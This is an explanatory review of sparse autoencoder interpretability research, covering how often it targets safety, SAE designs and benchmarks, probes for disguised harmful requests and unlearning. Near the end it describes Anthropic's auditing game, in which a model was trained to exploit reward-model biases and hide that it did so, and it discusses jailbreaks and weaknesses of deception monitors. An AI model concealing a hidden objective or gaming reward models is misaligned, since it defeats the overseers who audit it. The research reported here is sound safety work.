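A paper can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. Huben and colleagues' paper raises a concern about deceptive AI in its opening, but neither its topic nor its experiments are about safety. The abstract of "BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" doesn't mention safety, but Cywiński and Deja used the paper's training method in SAeUron, their system for blocking unwanted pictures. The method therefore has a safety use if misuse of image generators counts as a safety problem.

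Sentences that give AI safety as a paper's purpose are the easiest to find and probably the least informative. Researchers might include more or fewer of them depending on whether they are writing for funders or conference reviewers, even if their goals stay the same.

Uses are the hardest to count because the evidence is outside the papers. A citation doesn't show that anyone relied on a result, and a good benchmark score doesn't show that a company adopted the method. In 2025 the organisers of the Actionable Interpretability workshop were still asking for ways to "measure the real-world impact of interpretability insights", particularly in systems already in use. They also invited papers questioning whether practical use should be a goal of the research.

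### One study in eight

Lamsiyah and colleagues mainly counted topics. They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL's online archive, mostly for papers published between 2024 and 2026 at the main machine-learning and NLP conferences. They found 199 records and kept 138 after merging duplicates and removing work outside the survey's scope. They gave each study one primary topic. The totals and percentages below are calculated from their yearly counts.

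| Primary topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature methodology | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 | 33 | 24% |
| Dictionary design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 28 | 20% |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 14% |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 17 | 12% |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 9% |
| Speech and multimodal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 9% |
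| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6% |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6% |
| All studies | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 | 138 | 100% |

Safety made up 11% of the studies in both 2024 and 2025, and 14% in 2026. Dictionary design and feature methodology, the two topics about the method itself, made up 61 studies, or 44% of the total. Their share fell from half in 2024 to 39% in 2026. Speech and multimodal work changed the most, going from one study to 11 in the last year.

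These counts are too small to establish a trend. Even in a random sample, two safety studies out of 18 would be compatible with a true share of about 3% to 33%, and this sample was not random. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the patterns in their coding "do not establish field-wide research prevalence". The sources they list don't include the Alignment Forum, where some safety researchers still publish. They also date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that reached a conference in 2025 counts as a 2025 study.

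A bigger problem is that the sample starts too late to show a decline. Its only study from 2023 must be Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity", the only work from that year in the survey's reference list. Lamsiyah and colleagues put it under dictionary design. The label is accurate, since the paper is about learning a dictionary, but Bricken's team, which wrote it, had called this kind of research one of Anthropic's longest-term bets on AI safety.

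Conjecture's 2022 interim report would presumably have received the same label. Classifying the early, safety-led work by topic might therefore have yielded almost no safety papers. If safety motives became rarer after 2023, these figures could easily fail to show it.

### What do the safety studies study?

The 12% also depends on how broadly one defines safety. Lamsiyah and colleagues put unsupported answers, often called hallucinations, under knowledge and retrieval. Counting that whole category as safety would raise the total to 29 studies, or 21%, but would include some that are only about improving a search engine.

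A definition limited to deception and hidden aims would probably give a much smaller number. None of the titles in the survey's reference list mentions deception, though a paper can study it without naming it in the title.

The survey's discussion of controlling model behaviour gives a better idea of what the safety work involves. It covers 12 studies.

| Subject | Studies |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests, or steering a model towards safe answers | 4 |
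| Unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model | 4 |
| Limiting how further training can change a model | 2 |
| Backdoors | 2 |

Most of this work is about preventing misuse or keeping a model's existing safeguards working. The two backdoor studies come closest to the original worry about behaviour that ordinary tests miss. But someone planted those backdoors deliberately, whereas a deceptive model might develop hidden aims that nobody intended.

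Lamsiyah and colleagues also labelled studies by what researchers did with SAE features. Among studies of refusal, bias, unlearning and similar problems, 16 edited a model or built a system, 14 described features, six predicted or diagnosed something, and two traced how one part of a computation depends on another. A study can have several labels. The studies that predict or diagnose are closest to the original safety argument for SAEs, but they were less common in this sample than studies that used features to change behaviour.

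The labels don't show how good the experiments were. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a few chosen successes as weak evidence that a feature can control a model. Moderate evidence requires an improvement over a baseline and a check on the model's other abilities. For stronger evidence, researchers must also give the rival methods the same opportunity for tuning, and test for side effects and whether the change lasts. By this standard, Anthropic's demonstration with the word that Claude couldn't forget is weak evidence, but a count of safety experiments would give it the same weight as a controlled comparison of several methods.

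### Does affiliation predict purpose?

One might expect company and fellowship teams to write about safety and university teams to write about other things. Eleven works discussed earlier, whose purpose and main tests are clear from what they report, allow a rough check. Six come from companies or fellowships and five from universities. They aren't a random sample, so they show which combinations of team and purpose occur but not how common each is.

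| Work | Purpose | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| *Companies and fellowships* | | |
| Conjecture's interim report | Serve the group's AI safety goals | Recovering known features from artificial activations |
| Huben and colleagues | Address the risk of deceptive AI | Readability of features, and patching |
| Templeton and colleagues | Apply SAEs to a commercial model, with safety uses in mind | Labelling and steering features, with one small example of a false claim |
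| "BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" | Train SAEs better | Reconstruction of activations |
| "Interpretability as Compression" | Provide a theory for judging SAEs | How concisely an SAE describes activations |
| "Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks" | Provide metrics for SAEs | Removing chosen concepts |
| *Universities* | | |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | Explain and debug an image-text model | Effects of features on a classifier |
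| Surkov and colleagues | Understand an image generator | Editing pictures with features |
| Cywiński and Deja | Stop an image generator from producing unwanted content | Blocking styles and objects, including under attack |
| Bereska and Gavves | Help to prevent catastrophic outcomes from AI | None, as it is a review |
| Lamsiyah and colleagues | Explain how models represent language, and improve language systems | None, as it is a survey |

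Researchers' affiliations are a poor guide to how much their papers focus on safety. Bereska and Gavves, both at the University of Amsterdam, use some of the strongest safety language in this group, calling understanding AI "a societal imperative" and more than an academic pursuit. The three MATS papers on training and judging SAEs state no safety purpose in their abstracts, though their introductions may. Cywiński and Deja, a university team, produced the only work on the list that compares a protective measure with a range of competing methods.

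The tests in safety-motivated papers can also be far removed from the papers' stated purpose. Conjecture's test on artificial data was a sensible first step, because a method that can't recover features researchers planted themselves is unlikely to find ones hidden in a real model. But somebody still has to do the safety experiment later. If each paper improves the method and leaves that experiment to the next one, every introduction can truthfully state a safety purpose although nobody has tested whether the method serves it.

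### What the workshop organisers asked for

The calls for papers from the three mechanistic interpretability workshops became more explicit about safety over time.

| Workshop | Why the organisers said the field matters | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | Relying on models when the stakes are high, and dealing with undesirable behaviour | Anything that convincingly moves the field forward |
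| NeurIPS 2025 | Predicting behaviour, ensuring reliability and detecting deception, plus solving scientific mysteries | Work that helps researchers use internal states to understand networks |
| ICML 2026 | The same, with safety named in the workshop's abstract | All aspects of the field, including methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory |

The page for the 2024 workshop at ICML doesn't use the word "safety". Of the six topics the organisers listed, only the one on applications mentions specific problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Elsewhere on the page, they asked whether interpretability could beat strong alternatives in a "fair fight" at tasks like preventing jailbreaks or reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

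The five papers that won prizes in 2024 were more theoretical. First prize went to a study of how language models represent categories and hierarchies. Others tested whether circuits have the properties researchers claim for them, or used models that play board games to measure progress in dictionary learning. None of their titles mentions a safety problem.

A workshop organiser stressed the field's academic standing even when writing for safety researchers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), an announcement on the Alignment Forum, calls the event a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing academic legitimacy and a good chance to build the field. It also invites work that isn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability.

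In their description of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, the organisers wrote that the gap between what networks can do and what people understand about them limits efforts to "detect sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior". The next sentence is about scientific mysteries in machine learning. The home page of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026) repeats the paragraph word for word.

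In their abstract for the 2026 event, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote that not understanding networks causes significant problems "for safety and scientific understanding". They also planned a debate about the best route to safety, between ambitious interpretability and pragmatic interpretability, which tries to solve concrete safety problems with whatever method works. The debate suggests that safety was still a subject of the event.

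None of this affected whether a paper could get into the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. A study of verb agreement could meet the workshop's standard as easily as a study of lying. The organisers said in their *Reminder* (2025), sent the day before the deadline, that they would reject papers that played down or left out significant limitations, and that they would judge whether others could reproduce the work.

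The organisers' views may also differ from those of the people who submit. Neel Nanda helped organise all three workshops, and the London director of MATS was on the 2025 committee. The more explicit mentions of safety may reflect the views of this small group rather than those of the much larger group whose papers were accepted.

The *Call for Papers* (2025) for BlackboxNLP, the older NLP workshop, asks for work inspired by machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. It lists mechanistic interpretability as one topic among several and describes it as reverse engineering to understand "particular properties of neural models". An academic could take up the subject through this workshop to learn about language or the mind.

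### Is safety part of the definition?

Some researchers might not consider a study of verb agreement with no safety purpose fully part of the field. Bereska and Gavves write that mechanistic interpretability stands out mainly for its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely and its "strong motivation towards AI safety". This resembles what Saphra and Wiegreffe call the narrow cultural use of the term, which depends on the community a paper comes from.

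Bereska and Gavves don't use motive when they sort research into types, however. They distinguish four approaches by method:

- Behavioural research compares a model's inputs and outputs.
- Attributional research estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output.
- Concept-based research looks inside the model for high-level concepts that the researcher has chosen.
- Mechanistic research works upwards from individual components and looks for causes.

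They add that concept-based methods could also improve safety, for example by strengthening a model's representation of honesty. So by their own account, a safety motive doesn't distinguish mechanistic research from concept-based research, the field closest to it.

Including a safety motive in the definition of mechanistic interpretability would also make it impossible to test whether the field has kept its safety goals. Every study in the field would have a safety goal by definition, however many people used SAEs for other reasons.

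Lamsiyah and colleagues leave safety out of their criteria for judging SAE research. They ask whether the SAE recovers the structure it was meant to find, whether a feature's label predicts its behaviour, whether an explanation matches what the model computes, and whether the result works for its task. The same criteria would apply to a deception detector and a multilingual search engine. This makes methods easier to compare, but safety becomes one application among many.

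Their labels can't be used to count motives either, because they cover only how an SAE is built, what researchers do with its features, which language problem they study, and details such as the model and the data. To study motives, two people could independently record the topic, experiments and sentences about safety in every SAE paper that one conference accepted each year. Evidence that the work is used would have to come from elsewhere, such as the documents companies publish when they release a model. The sentences about safety would show only what researchers chose to tell readers, so somebody would also need to ask them why they did the work.

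## Has the field turned to measuring its own tools?

Papers on how to build or judge SAEs made up 44% of the studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues. Many compare a new design with older ones. At first, researchers did this mainly with two metrics that come almost directly from the SAE's training objective.

### How a training objective became a score

The two numbers measure sparsity and reconstruction. Researchers usually measure sparsity with L0, the average number of active features per token. For reconstruction, they use the squared error, or they put the rebuilt activation back into the model and check how much worse the model predicts the next token. Suppose a model's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 10 when a researcher replaces the activation with zeros, and is 2.4 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has recovered (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2) = 95% of the loss.

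An SAE with fewer active features (a lower L0) usually reconstructs activations less accurately. Researchers therefore train each design at several levels of sparsity, and a new design counts as an improvement if it reconstructs better at the same L0. This comparison needs no labels or human judgement. But Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could score best on it without explaining anything. It could store a separate direction for every activation and switch on one each time, which would give perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1.

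### What the new designs fix

Most of the well-known designs address a particular fault in an earlier one.

| Design | Fault it addresses | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | The L1 penalty makes active features too weak | Learns a threshold for each feature, and leaves values above it unchanged |
| TopK | The penalty controls the number of active features only indirectly | Keeps the k strongest features on every token |
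| BatchTopK | TopK gives simple and complicated tokens the same number of features | Keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens |
| Matryoshka | Large dictionaries break general features into narrow ones | Makes small parts of the dictionary rebuild the activation on their own |

JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, for example, turns feature strengths of 0.4 and 5 into 0 and 5. An ordinary ReLU with an offset of −1 would also remove the weak feature but would reduce the strong one to 4. TopK with k = 50 keeps 50 features for each of two tokens, while BatchTopK could keep 30 for one and 70 for the other.

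These changes don't improve every measure. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but its effect on the model's predictions was mixed when compared with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B. They also describe an experiment on artificial activations built from 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Allowing more active features normally improves reconstruction, so someone who looked only at the reconstruction score could easily have picked k = 50.

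### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. A feature for words that begin with S might become one for capital S and another for lowercase s. The split can be informative, but a researcher who finds only one of the two features will miss part of the concept.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the first letters of words, which a program can check. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" and fires on 95% of such words, but not on an arbitrary 5%. On those words, a more specific feature fires instead.

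The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation (3, 4) from the first worked example belongs to the word "short", where the first number represents that the word begins with S and the second represents everything else. An SAE can use two features at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7, or a single "short" feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5, for a penalty of 5. Both codes rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favors the single feature. With encoder weights (1, −0.75), the "starts with S" feature then has a strength of 3 on another S-word with activation (3, 0), but 0 on "short". The code for "short" still contains the information about its first letter, but in the "short" feature, which people would not label "starts with S".

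A Matryoshka SAE makes this less likely because its smallest set of features has to rebuild every activation without the other features. That set is too small to include a separate feature for each S-word, so a general feature is more useful there.

### Which SAE is best?

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they thought reconstruction at a given sparsity was necessary but not sufficient. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. SAEBench has eight measures:

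- Sparsity and reconstruction, as described above.
- Automated interpretability, a label-and-predict test like the one Huben and colleagues used.
- Sparse probing. A simple classifier has to detect a concept, such as a profession, from one or a few features.
- Absorption, using first letters.
- RAVEL. Editing features should make the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates the city with French.
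- Spurious correlation removal (SCR). A classifier has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, and removing a few gender features should stop it.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Removing the features for one profession should harm the detection of that profession and no other.
- Unlearning. Suppressing features should make the model fail questions about dangerous biology while it keeps its other knowledge.

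SCR and TPP build on the same method as Karvonen and Rager's earlier concept-erasure score.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, although they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK. Larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better and had more predictable labels, but most designs did worse on absorption and SCR as dictionary size increased. Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided this decline. Their advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia, however. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model representing concepts such as professions less well.

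SAEBench mainly ranks SAEs against each other. The paper acknowledges that other methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so a high rank doesn't mean an SAE is the right tool.

### Is an SAE better than something simpler?

Three more benchmarks compare SAEs with other methods. *MIB* has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Its four tasks are the indirect-object sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions.

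On the circuit track, researchers measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combine the results so that a method can't win through a lucky choice of circuit size. One score rewards circuits that perform the task well, and another rewards circuits that match the full model, including the parts of it that work against the right answer. Methods that estimate each component's effect, or learn which components to keep, did best.

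On the variable track, a method has to identify the part of an activation that holds the variable. Researchers then patch that part and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. Distributed alignment search, which learns suitable directions from labelled data, performed best, and SAE features did no better than neurons.

BlackboxNLP turned *MIB* into a competition in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, and nonlinear methods substantially improved results for finding variables. The gains from nonlinear methods need the same caution as results from flexible probes.

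*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well SAEs detect concepts and steer models toward them. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. A language model wrote example texts for each concept, including test passages that used a related word in a different sense.

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

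| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It beat SAEs at both tasks but was much worse than prompting at steering.

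The last two rows help explain the SAEs' poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to find the best feature for each concept, the gap between SAEs and difference in means shrank by about nine-tenths. Bad feature labels were therefore much of the problem, as the researchers suspected. But choosing features this way gives up the SAE's main advantage, that it needs no labelled data, and only brings its detection score level with that of counting words. It didn't improve steering at all.

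A later study suggests that feature labels partly explain the steering result too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched Gemma Scope features to the tags that people gave Stack Exchange forum posts. They filtered for common tags and for features likely to affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches from each forum. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained below prompting. The experiment shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that a typical feature does or that a user will find a good one for the concept they need.

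On the third benchmark, *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B has to answer in a chosen language. The benchmark has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and the score combines whether the answer is in the right language with whether it is relevant. The basic method was again a difference in means, computed on either the activations or the SAE's features.

| Method | Average score |
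|---|---|
| Difference in means on activations | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Prompting, with the instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Difference in means on SAE features | 42.3 |

The plain version beat the SAE version in every language. However, the selected settings used layer 20 for the plain version and layer 25 for the SAE version. This difference may explain part of the gap, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't treat the result as proof that the SAE's features are at fault. A fairer comparison would test both versions at the same layer.

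Prompting also scored a strangely low 7.1 when the target was English. That may point to a fault in the test, although leaving English out would raise the average only to about 70. Prompting did better than the plain difference in means in six languages, including Tibetan, Georgian and Swahili. These results and those from AxBench, where prompting won easily, suggest that the best way to control a model depends heavily on the task.

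### Do the scores measure what they should?

Researchers have also tested the scores on SAEs that should score poorly. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on randomised models scored about as well on some measures as SAEs trained on real models. One likely reason is that different words still produce different activations in a random network, so a feature can respond consistently to a word and receive a sensible label. Such a label would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned.

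Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. These partly random SAEs matched fully trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and editing a model's behaviour. If a partly random SAE can get the same score, the score is poor evidence that training found the model's own features.

Another check is to train an SAE twice from different random starting points. Paulo and Belrose did this and found that only about 30% of features appeared in both runs. The Arabic feature from 2023, which reappeared in a second model, may have been unusually stable. In a position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Song and colleagues proposed measuring this kind of consistency as a standard test, which would identify features that depend on the starting point. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can recur in every run and still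 have the wrong label.

The most detailed audit of SAEBench is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) by David Chanin, who helped make the benchmark and had earlier led the work on absorption. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Sparse probing with one feature gave an average accuracy of 0.722, but a difference between two SAEs had to exceed 0.035 to be reliable. A newer version of the test, which used 113 datasets instead of five and fitted the classifier more carefully, lowered this threshold to 0.004.

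Chanin then trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features and compared them with an ideal SAE that had those features built in. SCR at its standard setting ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the ideal one. On a real language model, SCR and TPP scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer, which would imply that training made it worse. Chanin recommends dropping both measures. Matryoshka SAEs had come first on five measures, including these two, so that result is now weaker, though the other three still support it.

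Finally, he trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best in each round of training.

Reconstruction is the most precise score SAE designers have, but Karvonen and colleagues showed that it doesn't reliably predict how useful an SAE will be. Most of the scores meant to capture usefulness are too noisy to guide small improvements. Chanin's comparisons of SAEs during training all used one language model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. Even so, a small gain claimed from a single training run now deserves a good deal of suspicion.

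### Is any of this for safety?

Only one of the four benchmarks, SAEBench, has a task that directly concerns a serious danger. The task tests the unlearning of knowledge about dangerous biology, but Karvonen and colleagues could use only one question set because Gemma 2 2B lacked the knowledge to be tested on most of those available. AxBench tests steering towards any concept on its list and mentions safety as a reason to want such control, but none of its tasks is about preventing harm. MIB and CLaS-Bench have no safety task either.

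This supports the view that benchmarks draw researchers away from safety. A student can improve a score on profession detection and publish the result without having to consider whether it would help anyone oversee a dangerous model. If the score is also unreliable, the work may not even produce a better SAE.

The opposing case is stronger for comparisons with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability has lacked agreed standards and that many papers don't compare their methods properly with alternatives. They cite Stephen Casper's 2023 argument that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools, and credit AxBench and *MIB* with starting to fix this. Safety researchers need such comparisons too. If a difference in means detects a concept better than an SAE does, a laboratory that wants a monitor should know that before it spends months training SAEs.

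The benchmarks also had non-academic motives. MATS and Open Philanthropy supported SAEBench, Open Philanthropy helped fund AxBench, and MATS supported Chanin's audit. Their involvement fits Open Philanthropy's complaint, in its 2025 call, that interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods.

On balance, the benchmarks have been more useful for exposing weak methods than for improving SAEs. The gap between 0.695 and 0.942 on AxBench is far too large to be noise, even if poor labels caused most of it, but the differences between similar SAE designs are often small enough to be noise.

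Tests on harmless subjects can also be relevant to safety. Absorption would be a serious fault in a deception monitor, because the feature it relies on might fail to activate in cases where a more specific feature activates instead. But measuring absorption requires a trusted label for every example. Such labels are easy to get for the first letter of a word, but for deception, researchers would first need a set of cases in which they already knew whether the model was deceiving anyone.

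## Do the methods help with safety tasks?

Labels for deception are hard to get, but some safety tasks have plenty. A company that wants to detect when people ask its chatbot for help with a crime can collect thousands of such requests and compare them with harmless ones. An ordinary probe needs only those examples and the model's activations. Two studies from 2025 compared ordinary probes with probes built on a few SAE features, and the ordinary probes did better in both. If SAEs recover the concepts a model uses, the SAE probes should do about as well, and they might be less affected by accidental patterns in the training data.

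### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline made the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and took the layer 20 activation at the last token.

For the ordinary probes, they trained five kinds of classifier on the whole activation. The simplest was logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. For the SAE probes, they passed the activation through a Gemma Scope dictionary and kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. They then ran logistic regression on those features alone. They scored the probes by AUC, which AxBench also uses for detection and on which guessing earns 0.5.

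The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had ordinary probes. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation examples and recorded its score on separate test examples, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. For example, if the best ordinary probe scores 0.89 on validation and 0.88 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.90 and 0.87, someone with both would choose the SAE probe and score 0.01 lower on the test. Choosing by test score would hide such losses, because among many SAEs one is likely to score well by luck.

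With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit in such easy conditions, so they also made the task harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | What the researchers did | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Trained on as few as two examples | No meaningful gain |
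| Imbalance | Varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95% | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Flipped up to half of the training labels | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | Tested on altered texts, such as translations, for eight datasets | Often worse |

For label noise and distribution shift, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because they could no longer rely on the validation examples to choose a probe.

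In one of the failures under distribution shift, a feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to several languages, but a user can't assume that every feature does.

Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about misuse of biology. Its researchers had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes use every token too, by learning which tokens to weight most heavily.

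The result was similar when they used SAEs to look for faults in datasets. In one dataset meant to separate human writing from ChatGPT's, a useful feature responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. But the researchers could have discovered this without an SAE, because their ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

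SAEs did better in one case, where a single feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences in a well-known dataset, including some that the dataset labelled as grammatical. For 1,000 of the sentences, a vote among three language models contradicted a quarter of the labels. On the sentences that seemed mislabelled, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

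Kantamneni and colleagues presented their ICML 2025 study as one data point on SAEs, not a verdict on the whole approach. They noted that even a perfect dictionary might help only a little with probing. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that wasn't statistically significant.

### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to what a company would need. They trained probes to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, then tested them on requests disguised in ways that weren't in the training data.

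The training set had about 4,000 prompts. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts, for example by asking the model to play a role. They also put harmful-looking text into harmless requests, such as a request to count the words in the text. For the hardest test, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals. A prompt counted as harmful even if its jailbreak stopped the model from refusing, so the probe had to detect the user's intent rather than the model's refusal.

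The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the hardest test. The best single SAE feature didn't fit the training prompts well. A probe on about 20 features did, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite because they thought a probe limited to a few features would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

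Smith and colleagues considered whether the SAEs' training data was the problem. Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on conversations in which the model replied, so the researchers trained them further on such conversations. This closed only about half of the gap.

They also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. On familiar prompts, it scored less than 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activation. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the improved SAEs. The reconstruction was therefore missing some of the information that identifies harmful requests. Directions missing from the dictionary could explain this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the known features in artificial data. But even a much better dictionary might not produce a good sparse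 probe if harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts.

SAEs did help prepare the data. In an early version of the training data, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed this because an SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes so well. They fixed the data before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probe benefited too. The experiment therefore somewhat understates what SAEs contributed.

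Even a probe that scores 0.999 can flag more harmless requests than harmful ones, so a company couldn't necessarily block every request it flags. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 99 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. It could still be very useful as a first filter that takes little compute, and Smith and colleagues thought linear probes could already do this kind of monitoring.

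The two studies are not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and the main experiments in both used Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of a Gemma 2 9B model. A fault in those SAEs could have affected both sets of results, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments with Llama Scope. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

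The DeepMind team called its own results "disheartening" but did not consider them enough on their own to change its priorities. Together with the other negative findings, these results led the team to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

### Removing knowledge, changing behaviour

Besides using features for detection, researchers can edit them to remove dangerous knowledge from a model or make it refuse more requests. They need to test both whether an edit changes the targeted behaviour and what else it changes.

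In 2024 Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make a language model unlearn knowledge related to bioweapons by holding the relevant SAE features at fixed values. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, this was less effective than existing methods.

Side effects are likely when dangerous and harmless knowledge share features. For instance, a feature for how viruses spread could be active both on a question about making a virus more contagious and on one about when to wear a mask. Suppressing the feature might spoil both answers, but the method would appear to succeed on a test that included only dangerous questions.

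The size of the side effects also depends on the target. SAeUron, the system for blocking unwanted pictures, did little harm to anything else when it removed artistic styles, but much more when it removed objects.

There are also some positive results on language models. Marks and colleagues used sparse feature circuits to remove a gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions, though deleting gendered words from the text also does well on that task. Karvonen and others found that, with few labelled examples, SAEs worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Smith and colleagues consider this kind of success rather niche, because a regular expression is an easy concept for an SAE to capture.

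Steering a model towards refusal has a similar problem to unlearning. An edit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often may also make it refuse harmless ones that look dangerous, so a useful test has to include both kinds. The DeepMind team's word-counting prompts would work as the harmless ones, since a model should count the words rather than refuse.

### A hidden objective and four teams

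An investigator often doesn't know what to look for, and so can't label examples of it. In 2025 Anthropic studied this situation with an auditing game. Its researchers trained a model with a secret objective, then four teams tried to find it and three succeeded.

The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers trained the target on invented documents describing 52 such biases, for example a preference for recipes with chocolate or for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to give users odd answers that exploited these biases, and to hide that it was doing so.

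The SAEs in this game had an advantage over most public ones because Anthropic had trained them on the target's own activations and on data that included the documents about the biases. A developer auditing its own model could do the same, but an outsider usually couldn't.

Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, and people who know the answer can't play again. So Anthropic built an AI agent that could repeat the game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agent solved it in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

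Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, were key to the agent's success. In one demonstration, the agent used interpretability to examine the model's internals and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. To test this, the agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water.

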